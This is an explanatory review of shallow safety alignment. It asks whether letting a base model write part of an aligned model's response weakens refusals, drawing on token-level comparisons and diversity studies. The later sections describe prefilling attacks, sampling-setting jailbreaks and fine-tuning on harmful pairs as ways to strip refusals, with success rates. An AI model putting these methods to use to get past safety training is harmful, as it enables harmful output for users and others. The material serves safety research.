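# Shallow safety alignment and the risk of letting a base model write part of a response

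## Base models, aligned models and the reason to combine them

Shallow safety alignment is safety training that changes a language model's predictions mainly over the first few words of a response. It has become a practical concern for text-generation methods that let an earlier version of a model, from before its safety training, write part of each answer. These methods exist because the training that makes a model helpful and safe also makes its answers more alike.

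### How a language model writes

A language model writes in tokens, each of them a word or part of a word. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure draws one token from that distribution. The drawn token joins the text, and the model computes a fresh distribution for the next position, conditioned on the prompt and on everything written so far. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_t$ the token at position $t$, the probability of a whole response of $N$ tokens is the product of the probabilities at each step:

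$$P(y_1,\dots,y_N \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Suppose a user asks for a summer destination in the United States. After "You could visit the", many continuations are plausible. Once the sampler has drawn "Grand", the token "Canyon" has nearly all the probability, and the sentences that follow will be about Arizona. Ordinary generation can't delete tokens, so a model can correct a mistake only by writing more text after it. Early tokens therefore influence more of the response than later ones do.

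Two common settings change how tokens are sampled. Temperature flattens or sharpens the probability distribution. Nucleus sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.9. Both settings adjust the distribution the model produces, so they have little effect when one token already has nearly all of the probability.

### Base models, aligned models and refusals

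A base model has learned only to predict text. Given a question, it may answer it or continue with more questions, since its training data contains both patterns. Developers turn it into an aligned model through further training, usually supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, followed by training on preferences between answers. Methods for the second stage include reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reinforcement-learning step. Meta's Llama-3-8B is a base model, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct is its aligned counterpart. The two have the same architecture, which makes it easy to compare their predictions at each position or to switch between them mid-sentence.

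A refusal is a response that declines the user's request. Aligned models should refuse harmful requests, and their refusals often start with words such as "I can't help with that". The first few tokens of any response are its opening. A response that opens with "I can't" continues very differently from one that opens with "Sure, here is".

Researchers often measure how far alignment has moved a model's predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the next token,

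$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\ln\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

The sum is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they separate. In an invented case with only two possible tokens, the aligned model starts its response to a harmful request by giving "I" (as in "I can't") a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1, while the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence of the aligned model from the base model is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. Later in the response, the aligned model might split its probability 0.60 to 0.40 between two tokens where the base model splits it 0.55 to 0.45, which gives a divergence of about 0.005. The result depends on the order of the two distributions, and the divergence of the base model from the aligned model at the start of the response is 1.36.

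### What alignment costs in variety

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked the base model Llama-3.1 and four aligned versions for a random integer from 0 to 10, and collected 1,500 valid answers from each. The aligned models heavily favoured 7, and Meta's own aligned version gave it most of the time. By a standard measure of distance from an even spread, the aligned models were roughly ten or more times worse than the base model. Seven was also the base model's most frequent answer, though by a much smaller margin, so alignment seems to have amplified an existing bias.

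The predictability that aligned models showed when rolling dice also hurt them in games. West and Potts had the models play rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that could see their move probabilities and counter the most likely move. The base model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) won 34% of rounds and lost 49%, while Meta's aligned version won 17% and lost 67%. In a small poetry contest, human judges found the base models' poems the most original. The aligned models' poems tended to be more pleasant but less original.

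For everyday requests, the harder problem is deciding whether two answers really differ. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) count two answers as distinct if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A story with the same plot and new character names does not count as distinct. They trained a classifier on 1,000 hand-labelled pairs of answers, and it agreed with their labels on 79% of another 100 pairs, so the counts are somewhat noisy. They tested twenty aligned models, and several of the best known, including GPT-4o, gave fewer than three distinct answers in ten attempts.

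Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied this method to the Llama-3-8B pair in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*. They took open-ended requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and sampled ten answers to each request from each model. The base model produced 8.13 distinct answers on average and the aligned model 2.58. They measured quality with a reward model, a separate model trained to score answers by how well people would like them. On the 1 to 10 scale to which the NoveltyBench procedure converts these scores, the aligned model scored 7.62 and the base model 1.28.

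The base model's score is close to the bottom of that scale, so its eight distinct answers are less impressive than they may seem. Counting distinct answers does not penalise rambling, and an answer that drifts off the subject counts as different from one that stays on it. Some of the variety that alignment removes is surely unwanted.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the loss of diversity in Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released a checkpoint from each stage of training. Across 15 tasks, with 16 answers per prompt, the effective number of different answers fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished models. On six tasks with checkable answers, the researchers distinguished between the loss due to removing wrong answers and the loss of variety among correct ones. The split depended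 heavily on the task. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for less than 10% of the loss on HumanEval, a programming test, but 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions about form.

The trade-off between quality and diversity is clearest in fiction. The effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for the aligned models, but an AI judge preferred the aligned models' stories in more than 97% of comparisons.

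Karouzos and colleagues also tried suppressing the written reasoning that some of these models produce before they answer. Accuracy dropped on hard tasks, and variety did not return. They concluded that the narrowing is in the model's weights and that changes at generation time alone cannot fix it. But their experiment only changed how a single model generates. Bringing back the base model adds a second set of weights, in which the variety still exists. Wang and colleagues used this idea to build a system called BACo, in which a rule decides, token by token, whether the base model or the aligned model writes next.

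### The branching factor

Counts of distinct answers compare finished responses, so they cannot show where in a response the variety disappears. For that, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, use the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. It rests on entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For a single position with token probabilities $p_i$, the entropy is $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, and $e^H$ converts it into a number of equally likely options. Four tokens with a probability of 0.25 each give exactly 4. One token at 0.97 and three at 0.01 give about 1.18: four tokens are possible, but the model has barely more than one real choice. For a response of $N$ tokens, the branching factor is

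$$B = \exp\!\left(\frac{H(Y_1,\dots,Y_N \mid x)}{N}\right)$$

where the entropy is now that of the whole response, spread evenly over its length.

No one can compute this exactly, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. Yang and colleagues estimated it from 50 sampled responses per prompt. For short responses, they calculated the entropy at every step. For long ones, they used the average negative log-probability of the sampled tokens, which approaches the average entropy as the response gets longer. A limited sample misses rare continuations, so the absolute values are best read as lower bounds. The ratio between a base model and its aligned version is more reliable, because the two share a vocabulary and the bias affects both.

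In the Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, the base model's branching factor was roughly two to five times that of the aligned model. At the start of the output, it was often close to ten times as large, for instance 12 compared with 1.2. This difference compounds with each token, so if those two values held for five tokens, the base model would have about 250,000 effective openings and the aligned model between two and three.

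The size of the gap varies with the model and the task. It was smallest for OLMo-2, an earlier generation of the Olmo family. It nearly vanished on science and mathematics questions with the temperature lowered to 0.6, where the branching factor was 1.31 for the base Llama-3-70B and 1.28 for its aligned version. Lower temperature reduces the variety of both models' outputs, and a question with one right answer leaves less room for variety. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) also found a smaller effect. It followed Zephyr, another open model, through its training stages on 200 questions and attributed to DPO a 34% drop in average entropy per token, from 1.175 to 0.776. This is equivalent to a drop from about 3.2 effective choices to 2.2. However, the average covers up to 100 tokens and could hide a sharper drop at the start of the response.

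The branching factor usually falls as the text gets longer, in base models as well as aligned ones and even when the prompt is a string of random characters, so alignment is not the only thing that narrows a response. To separate the two effects, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a model's output with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then generally fell again as the model wrote more. They conclude that conditioning on what it has already written narrows a model's options, and that alignment lowers the branching factor overall and makes its early fall steeper.

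Changing the sampling settings adds little variety to an aligned model's output because the model has so few options left. Where in the response a method tries to add variety also matters. When Yang and colleagues interrupted a reasoning model's answers partway through and sampled new continuations from that point, accuracy dropped sharply. They advise branching early, while several good continuations are still available.

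### Variety and refusals meet at the opening

More recent work on training models to reason supports the same conclusion. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the distribution over the first meaningful token is still highly concentrated in recent models and in models of up to 72 billion parameters. Yet unlikely first tokens lead to correct answers nearly as often as likely ones, so a more varied opening loses little accuracy on this kind of problem. In one example, responses that began with "Convert" and "Initially", the model's 19th and 20th most likely first tokens, reached the same correct answer as responses that began with the top two.

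Much of BACo's effect also comes near the start of a response. With the best switching rule that Wang and colleagues tested, the base model's share of the tokens was high there and then declined, although the aligned model always supplied the very first token. A user who asks for a poem or a holiday idea and wants variety would hope for this.

When a request is harmful, a narrow opening may be useful. An aligned model that puts nearly all of its probability on "I can't" has a very low branching factor at that point, but so does one that begins every poem with the same phrase. Branching factor therefore doesn't distinguish a protective refusal from repetitive writing. A high score on NoveltyBench doesn't measure refusals either, because Zhang and colleagues filtered inappropriate prompts out of its user requests. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in their impact statement that greater diversity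 might amplify harmful output where safeguards are missing, and they recommend using BACo with standard content filters.

Alignment reduces variety most at the start of a response, which is also where an aligned model's refusals usually begin. If a base model writes the opening to restore variety, does that also weaken refusals?

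## Which tokens alignment changes

When a base model writes part of a response, it directly changes the response only at the tokens where the aligned model would have chosen something else. Those tokens are a small minority. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simple way to find them, which several later studies have reused.

### Comparing the two models token by token

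The aligned model first answers a question by greedy decoding, which means taking the most probable token at every step instead of sampling. The researchers then go through the finished answer position by position. At each position they give the base model the question and the aligned model's answer up to that point, and compute the base model's probabilities for the next token. They sort the vocabulary by those probabilities and record where the aligned model's token comes in the list. If $q$ is the question and $o_t$ the token at position $t$, this base rank is

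$$\eta_t = 1 + \#\{v : P_{\text{base}}(v \mid q, o_{<t}) > P_{\text{base}}(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\}$$

where # counts the tokens $v$ that the base model rates as more probable. A rank of 1 makes the position unshifted, because the base model would also have written that token under greedy decoding. Ranks 2 and 3 make it marginal: the token was not the base model's top choice, but sampling could easily have produced it. Lin and colleagues call every position with a rank below third place shifted.

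In an invented but realistic example, an aligned model begins its answer with "Thank you for asking!" The base model might rank "Thank" 60th, since few documents answer a question that way. After "Thank", it would probably rank "you" first and "for" first or second. The method would count "Thank" as shifted and the other tokens as unshifted or marginal.

On 1,000 test questions, 77.7% of tokens were unshifted between Llama-2-7B and its chat version, 14.5% were marginal, and 7.8% were shifted. The paper gives a range of 5 to 7% shifted across three pairs of models, which does not quite match, but the share is small in every case. The other two pairs were Llama-2 with Vicuna and Mistral with Mistral-Instruct. Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct were tuned using only supervised fine-tuning.

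Many of the shifted tokens concern manner more than content. They include greetings and pleasantries ("Hello", "Thank", "Great"), words that introduce a list ("Here") and the start of "Remember", which tends to introduce closing advice. Tokens from disclaimers and refusals also shift often, including "However", "cannot", "sorry" and "apolog". Tokens that carry factual content mostly don't shift. In an answer about a dog breed, for example, "Chihuahua" and most of the details of the animal's weight and length were at unshifted positions.

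The difference between the models also shrinks as the answer gets longer. Lin and colleagues found that the KL divergence fell, while the base model's probability for the aligned model's token rose and could come close to 1 by the end. That token's average rank in the base model's predictions dropped below 5 soon after the fifth token.

### Where the base model is uncertain

The base rank can be computed only after an aligned model has written the answer. In *NUDGING*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) looked for a signal in the base model alone, because they wanted a decoding method that uses a small aligned model only when a large base model needs it. They compared Llama-2-70B, Gemma-2-27B and OLMo-7B with their aligned versions on 200 questions each from a mathematics test, a general-knowledge test and a set of open-ended instructions. Their "alignment-related" positions are those with a base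 rank below third place, so they match Lin and colleagues' shifted positions.

Fei and colleagues found that the probability a base model gives its top token helps predict where alignment will change that token. When Llama-2-70B gave its top token a probability below 0.1 on the mathematics questions, the aligned version's top token was different more than 90% of the time. A cutoff of 0.5 picked out only about 11% of all positions, but these included over 80% of the alignment-related ones. They attribute this to the base model having seen little text in the style of an AI assistant during training, so it spreads its probability over many tokens where an assistant would use a set phrase.

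Many of the uncertain positions may be unrelated to alignment. If about 7% of all positions are alignment-related, as in the earlier study, then 80% of them account for 5.6 of the 11 percentage points below the cutoff. By that rough estimate, the aligned model chose one of the base model's top three tokens at almost half of the uncertain positions. A model may be unsure of the next word for other reasons, such as a story that could continue in many ways.

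The other 20% of alignment-related positions would make up about 1.4% of the text, or about three tokens in a 200-token answer. At these positions, the base model gives one token a probability of at least 50%, but the aligned model writes a token outside the base model's top three. If such a token starts a refusal, a rule based only on the base model's confidence will miss it.

### Reinforcement learning and the first two tokens

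Developers now train many models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), a different group from the developers of BACo, measured how this training changes a model's predictions at each token position. They trained base models from the Olmo 3 and Qwen3 families on mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers and using no supervised fine-tuning beforehand. Then they gave the base and trained models identical text and computed the KL divergence between their predictions, in both directions, at each of the first 4,096 positions.

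The divergence peaked within the first two positions and stayed small afterwards. Much of the change was in how responses begin. For Olmo-3-7B, training raised the probability of opening with a full stop (which completes the last sentence of the prompt), a blank line and "Okay" from 0.14 to 0.65. For Qwen3-14B, it raised the probability of "Alright," from 0.04 to 0.58.

One experiment tested how much the opening of an answer mattered by having one version of Olmo-3-7B begin each answer and the other finish it. The switch came two tokens after the first blank line.

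| Opening written by | Rest written by | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
| Base model | Trained model | 43.7% |
| Trained model | Trained model | 75.1% |
| Trained model | Base model | 77.7% |

The base model did as well as the trained model when it continued from the trained model's opening, while the trained model lost nearly all of its advantage when it continued from the base model's. A decoding method that has a base model start the response puts the trained model in the same position. The experiment shows that a trained model may fail to recover from an opening it would not have written, but it covered mathematics, so it doesn't show whether a refusal would disappear in the same way.

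The result may be weaker for other models. Wang and colleagues note that the later training data of the Olmo base model contained many worked solutions, 83% of which began with "Okay", so the model could easily have learned to associate that word with careful reasoning. None of the openings they tried helped Llama-3.1-8B. They also caution that longer, multi-stage training may add abilities that no opening could bring out in a base model.

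*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), another study of reinforcement learning, found changes spread more widely through the response. It compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained to reason, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence. The divergence was near zero at more than 98% of positions under SimpleRL, a training recipe that keeps the model fairly close to its starting point, and at more than 83% under DAPO, which allows larger changes. The average divergence was highest at the start of the response, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops, but in individual responses large differences were scattered throughout.

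### Early, stylistic or uncertain

Research on alignment has produced three overlapping claims about which tokens it changes: those early in a response, stylistic tokens, and those where the base model is uncertain. Summaries often merge these claims, although they rest on different measurements and have different exceptions.

The best-supported finding is that, on average, the changes are concentrated near the start of the response. This pattern appears in chat models from 2023 and reasoning models from 2026, but it depends on the kind of training. Meng and colleagues found that in a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained with supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, the divergence was still greatest near the start but remained elevated across the whole response.

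Reasoning models' token choices can also diverge further from those of non-reasoning models as a response continues. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, applied the greedy comparison to a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters and smaller models with 1.5 billion. The share of positions where the top choices differed fell to around 20%, then rose back to around 30%. Within each sentence, it fell from about 40% to 15% over the first several tokens. The reasoning model kept starting sentences with words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and disagreement rose again with each new sentence. The difference in model size is unlikely to be the main cause, because a small model trained on similar reasoning text matched the large one closely from the start.

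The tokens that alignment changes look stylistic, and Lin and colleagues group refusal words with discourse markers and other matters of style. But the choice between "sure" and "sorry", which carry little information themselves, can decide whether a user gets an answer at all. A word list is also not enough to identify the important tokens. In the data from Meng and colleagues, "the" was one of the words that appeared most often at high-divergence positions, although the two models barely differed at the great majority of its occurrences.

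The link between large changes and the base model's uncertainty varies with the training method. Under SimpleRL, most large changes occurred where the base model was uncertain. DAPO also overrode predictions the base model was confident in. A developer who uses uncertainty to choose where to intervene is therefore relying on a pattern that might not hold for another training method.

A typical refusal begins early in the response and uses words that these studies would class as stylistic. Whether the base model is uncertain at that point depends on the request and the prompt's layout. We can't infer this from averages over mathematics problems or general questions, and the KL divergence on harmful answers has to be measured separately.

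### Is alignment superficial?

The small number of shifted tokens is now a standard argument for the superficial alignment hypothesis. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, the initial training on text prediction, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. They fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Human judges rated the resulting model's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. Lin and colleagues saw their token counts as direct evidence for this hypothesis.

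The hypothesis is about where a model's abilities come from. It is easy to confuse with shallow safety alignment, which is about which part of a response safety training affects. A model could have learned everything it knows in pretraining and still have safety training that affects every part of an answer.

The token counts need careful interpretation, even as evidence for the hypothesis, because Lin and colleagues measured agreement along text the aligned model had written. At every position the base model received the aligned model's prefix, so wherever the two had disagreed earlier, the prefix contained the aligned model's token. Generating on its own, the base model would soon have produced different text. If its top choice matched the aligned model's with a probability of 77.7% at each position, independently of the others, it would reproduce the aligned model's first ten tokens only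 about 8% of the time ($0.777^{10} \approx 0.08$). The true figure is probably lower, since the models differ most at the start.

For mathematics, Wang and colleagues partly addressed this problem by repeating their measurement on text that the base model had written. The divergence again peaked at the opening, so in their experiments the pattern did not depend on which of the two models supplied the text.

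A count of changed tokens also doesn't measure how much each one matters. Two models can agree on 95% of tokens while the other 5% account for the whole difference in performance. Meng and colleagues tested this by swapping tokens at positions where the models diverged strongly. When the base model wrote most of each answer and fewer than 4% of the tokens came from the SimpleRL version, accuracy on a hard mathematics competition rose from about 8% to over 25%, which matched the trained model. In the opposite experiment, they replaced around 5% of the trained model's tokens (29 per response) with the base model's, and accuracy fell to the base model's level. Most of the replacements looked reasonable to a human reader.

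Accuracy in these experiments changed gradually with the number of swaps, which suggests that the gains came from many small decisions throughout the response. This fits poorly with the Olmo result, where the opening alone was enough. The strong association between "Okay" and reasoning in Olmo's training data may explain the difference.

The cutoff at third place hides some of these decisions. At the positions where the SimpleRL version differed most from its base model, over 90% of its top tokens were already among the base model's top three. The share for DAPO was over 80%. Those tokens would count as unshifted or marginal under Lin and colleagues' categories. Reinforcement learning mostly promoted tokens that the base model already ranked highly, and those promotions changed the answers.

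Yang and colleagues take a more favourable view of the hypothesis. They had the base model Llama-3-70B write most of each response, with the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplying a single word whenever the base model's confidence was low. Most of these words came early, and the base model's branching factor then fell as it does in aligned models. They infer that these low-branching continuations already existed in the base model and that alignment steers towards them. The swapping experiments are compatible with this. The disagreement is over whether a change that is small in extent but decides the outcome should be called superficial.

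Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) also tested the hypothesis, without counting tokens, in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned models on increasing numbers of examples and found that formatting errors nearly stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving. They also trained Llama-3-8B on either the 1,000 general examples from *LIMA* or 1,000 school mathematics problems. The model trained on general examples solved 14.7% of the test problems and the model trained on mathematics solved 46.5%, yet an AI judge preferred the general model's answers 84.4% of the time. This undermines evidence based on preferences, including the comparison with GPT-4, because a judge may reward style when the answer is wrong. Raghavendra and colleagues call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*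 (2026) found a similar division in OLMo-2-1B, which learned the form of an answer from a little supervised fine-tuning and improved its reasoning during reinforcement learning.

Part of the dispute comes from the vagueness of words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity: the length of the shortest program that brings a given model to a given score on a task. The program can contain a prompt, training data or new weights. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$,

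$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The hypothesis then becomes the claim that many hard tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest such program exactly, but any working program gives an upper limit. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a short paragraph, brought the base model Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on school mathematics problems. Without help, the base models tested had scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of around 150 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much longer ones barely improved on that.

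On this account, the critics and the defenders can both be right, because a good score may take very little added information while the last few points take a great deal. Before post-training, however, the models sometimes needed programs of megabytes or even gigabytes to reach their best performance, and afterwards very short ones were enough. Post-training made abilities far easier to reach, which is a substantial change even if the abilities were already there. The study tested mathematics, translation and following instructions, but not refusals.

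In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) changed only the final layer of a base model, which converts its internal state into token probabilities. This was enough for safety and for avoiding toxic language, but a gap remained in mathematics and factual accuracy. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object to defining superficiality by a change to the final layer, but their objection does not challenge the safety scores.

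Only 13 of the 1,000 examples in *LIMA* showed the model how to reject a harmful request in part or in full. Zhou and colleagues then tested the model on 30 sensitive prompts, and it responded safely to 80% of them. It responded safely to six of the ten prompts with malicious intent, and was more likely to give an unsafe answer when the intent was only implied.

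## How refusals depend on the first few tokens

The earlier token comparisons mostly used harmless questions. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) made similar comparisons on harmful requests. It introduced the term shallow safety alignment for training that mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, which is enough to produce a basic refusal. A model with deep safety alignment can still refuse even if its response begins with harmful text.

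Qi and colleagues illustrate the difference with an extreme case. Let $x$ be a harmful request and $h$ a harmful answer, with first token $h_1$ and remaining tokens $h_{>1}$. Safety training might reduce the probability of $h_1$ to zero and leave the model certain to write the rest once $h_1$ is there:

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x)\,P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1) = 0 \times 1 = 0$$

This model never writes $h$ by itself, so it would pass a safety test that consists of asking harmful questions and reading the answers. But if $h_1$ comes from another source, the model completes the harmful answer every time. Real models are less extreme, and the experiments measure how close they come to this behavior.

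Qi and colleagues tested the base and aligned versions of Llama-2-7B, from 2023, and Gemma-7B, from 2024. These models are small and old by current standards. The requests came from HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and GPT-4 judged whether each response was harmful.

### Giving a base model a refusal phrase

The aligned models nearly always began their refusals with the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and the aligned Gemma model began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. These phrases are a very small part of the response, and one example refusal from Qi and colleagues is 325 tokens long.

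This uniformity could be only a habit of style, with the decision to refuse spread over the whole response. To measure the effect of the opening phrase itself, Qi and colleagues started the responses of base models, which had no safety training, with a refusal phrase and let the models write the rest. The table gives the harmful-response rate for each phrase.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
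|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Even the least effective phrase reduced harmful responses by about three quarters in Llama-2 and by more than four fifths in Gemma. The longer phrases worked better, probably because they are harder to continue with an answer. An answer can still follow "I apologize", but is much less likely to follow "I apologize, but I cannot".

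Qi and colleagues' explanation is that base models learn in pretraining that people in ordinary text rarely fulfil a request they have just declined. Safety training could therefore take a shortcut and teach the model only to start with a refusal phrase, since the base model could already do most of what is needed to complete the refusal.

The experiment shows that this shortcut exists, but it can't show that the developers' training used it. The base models also remained slightly less safe than the aligned ones. With the best phrase, Llama-2's base model still gave harmful responses to about seven of the 330 requests, while the aligned version gave none with or without a phrase. GPT-4 judged only whether a response was harmful, so a base model that wrote nonsense after "I cannot" would score as well as one that explained its refusal.

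This resembles one half of the Olmo experiment in mathematics, where the base model did as well as the trained model when it continued from the trained model's opening. It is fairly encouraging for base drafting, provided the aligned model writes the complete refusal phrase before the base model takes over. However, the table includes no phrase shorter than two words, and BACo guarantees only that the aligned model writes the first token, which might be just "I".

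### Following a harmful answer token by token

Qi and colleagues next looked for signs that aligned models had taken the shortcut. They needed harmful answers on which to compare the aligned and base models, but aligned models rarely write them. They therefore obtained an answer to each of the 330 requests from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose safeguards no longer worked. At each position, they gave both models the request and the harmful answer up to that point, and computed the KL divergence of the aligned model from the base model. In both model families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones.

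Lin and colleagues had found a similar decline in divergence, but they measured it on answers that the aligned model had written. Here the text is one that the aligned model would almost never produce. A large divergence at the start is expected, since the aligned model gives a refusal high probability there and the base model doesn't. The later positions are more informative. If the aligned model could recover, it would keep giving some probability to breaking off the answer, while the base model would give it almost none, so the divergence would stay high. Instead, the aligned models' predictions came to resemble those of the base models, which suggests that they were no longer likely to refuse.

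Qi and colleagues warn that KL divergence is a neutral measure, which shows that two distributions differ but not which is safer. A low value can also be misleading, because small differences add up over a long response. Suppose that at every position the base model has a 0.01% chance of breaking off and the aligned model a 1% chance, with otherwise identical predictions. The divergence at each position is then only about 0.04, which would be barely visible on a graph. Over 300 tokens, the aligned model would break off in about 95% of its responses and the base model in about 3%. Testing whether a model recovers from a harmful opening therefore requires letting it continue the response.

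### Giving an aligned model a harmful opening

For that test, Qi and colleagues supplied the first tokens of the same harmful answers to the aligned models and let them continue. The harmful-response rate rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied opening got longer. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rate was 42.1% with five tokens, 51.5% with ten, 56.1% with twenty and 57.0% with forty.

Most of the increase came from the first five tokens, and the next 35 added only 15 percentage points, as one would expect if the refusal depended on the opening. But the curve levelled off well below 100%. Even after forty tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful responses to only 57% of the requests, while the base model's rate was 68.6% with no supplied opening. Safety training therefore seems to have had some effect beyond the first few tokens, even though most of the protection is "shallow".

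In a prefilling attack, someone deliberately exploits this weakness by writing the beginning of the model's response, which requires an interface that allows it. Other attacks work indirectly, by searching for an input that makes the model likely to start by agreeing. Qi and colleagues argue that shallow safety alignment helps explain why these attacks work, but they don't claim that it explains every vulnerability.

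One of the attacks Qi and colleagues discuss is closer to ordinary text generation, because the model writes every token itself. The attacker samples responses under many different settings, such as a higher temperature, until one of them is harmful. This made Llama-2-7B-Chat produce harmful responses to 54.9% of the HEx-PHI requests and 84.3% of the requests in another benchmark, MaliciousInstruct. These rates are high partly because the attacker makes repeated attempts. Qi and colleagues think an unusual sampling setting occasionally makes the response start with something other than a refusal, after which little prevents it from becoming harmful. The settings affect every token, so the attack alone can't show that the opening was responsible. A further experiment supports their explanation, because extra training on recovering from harmful openings sharply reduced both rates.

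The prefilling figures come from tests where the supplied openings were taken from harmful answers, so they don't measure what happens when a base model writes the opening. An opening from a harmful answer both replaces the refusal phrase and commits the response to helping. If losing the refusal phrase is enough to cause the harm, almost any opening from a base model would be dangerous. But if the harm comes from the commitment to help, the danger depends on how often a base model's opening contains one. A base model might instead repeat the question or change the subject, and an aligned model could be much more likely to refuse after that.

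A prefilled opening is also an unbroken run of tokens, while a router can return control to the aligned model after a single token. The Olmo experiment did use a base model's own openings, but only in mathematics.

### Removing refusals by fine-tuning

Someone who can change a model's weights doesn't need to supply an opening. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 pairs of harmful requests and harmful answers, using 64 pairs in each training step. The harmful-response rate climbed within a few steps:

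| Training steps | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 22.4% |
| 4 | 76.4% |
| 6 | 87.9% |

By the sixth step, the model had processed 384 examples, so it had seen each pair about four times.

To see what changed, the researchers measured the loss and the size of the gradient for each token of a harmful answer. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives that token, and the size of the gradient determines how much training on that token changes the weights. Both were much larger for the first few tokens. An aligned model gives very little probability to a helpful opening after a harmful request, so training has the most to correct there. The researchers then had the fine-tuned models answer the HEx-PHI requests and measured the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models along those answers. The divergence was largest at the early tokens.

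Harmful fine-tuning causes the largest changes at the token positions where the aligned models differed most from their base models. This correlation is somewhat predictable, since every training example began by complying, so training had to change the model's predictions for the early tokens. Better evidence comes from a variant in which Qi and colleagues penalised changes to the first five tokens much more heavily than changes to later ones. The attack success rate was 4.6% with this penalty, compared with 88.9% without it. If refusals depended equally on the whole response, protecting five tokens should have helped far less.

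Llama-2-7B-Chat also refused fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data. Training it on SAMSum, a collection of conversations with summaries, raised its harmful-response rate from 1.5% to 23.4%. The same data raised the aligned Gemma model's rate only from 1.8% to 2.0%, so the fragility varies between models.

These results concern changes to the weights. A decoding scheme changes neither model's weights, so it can remove a refusal only through the text it puts in front of the aligned model. The fine-tuning results are still relevant as evidence that a model can lose its refusals and keep nearly all of its other behaviour through changes concentrated in the opening of its responses.

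### Measurements on newer models

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) repeated the prefilling test on later models with much longer openings. The models included Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests and collected its answers, which averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They then gave each tested model the beginning of each answer and searched the next 50 tokens it wrote for refusal wording.

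On AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, supplying the first 25 tokens of a response reduced refusals from about 100% to below 10% in models including gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4's refusals took more tokens to reduce, but with 100 tokens it refused less than 25% of the time. With 500 tokens, the aligned Gemma-2-9B refused between 0% and 1.3% of requests, depending on the benchmark.

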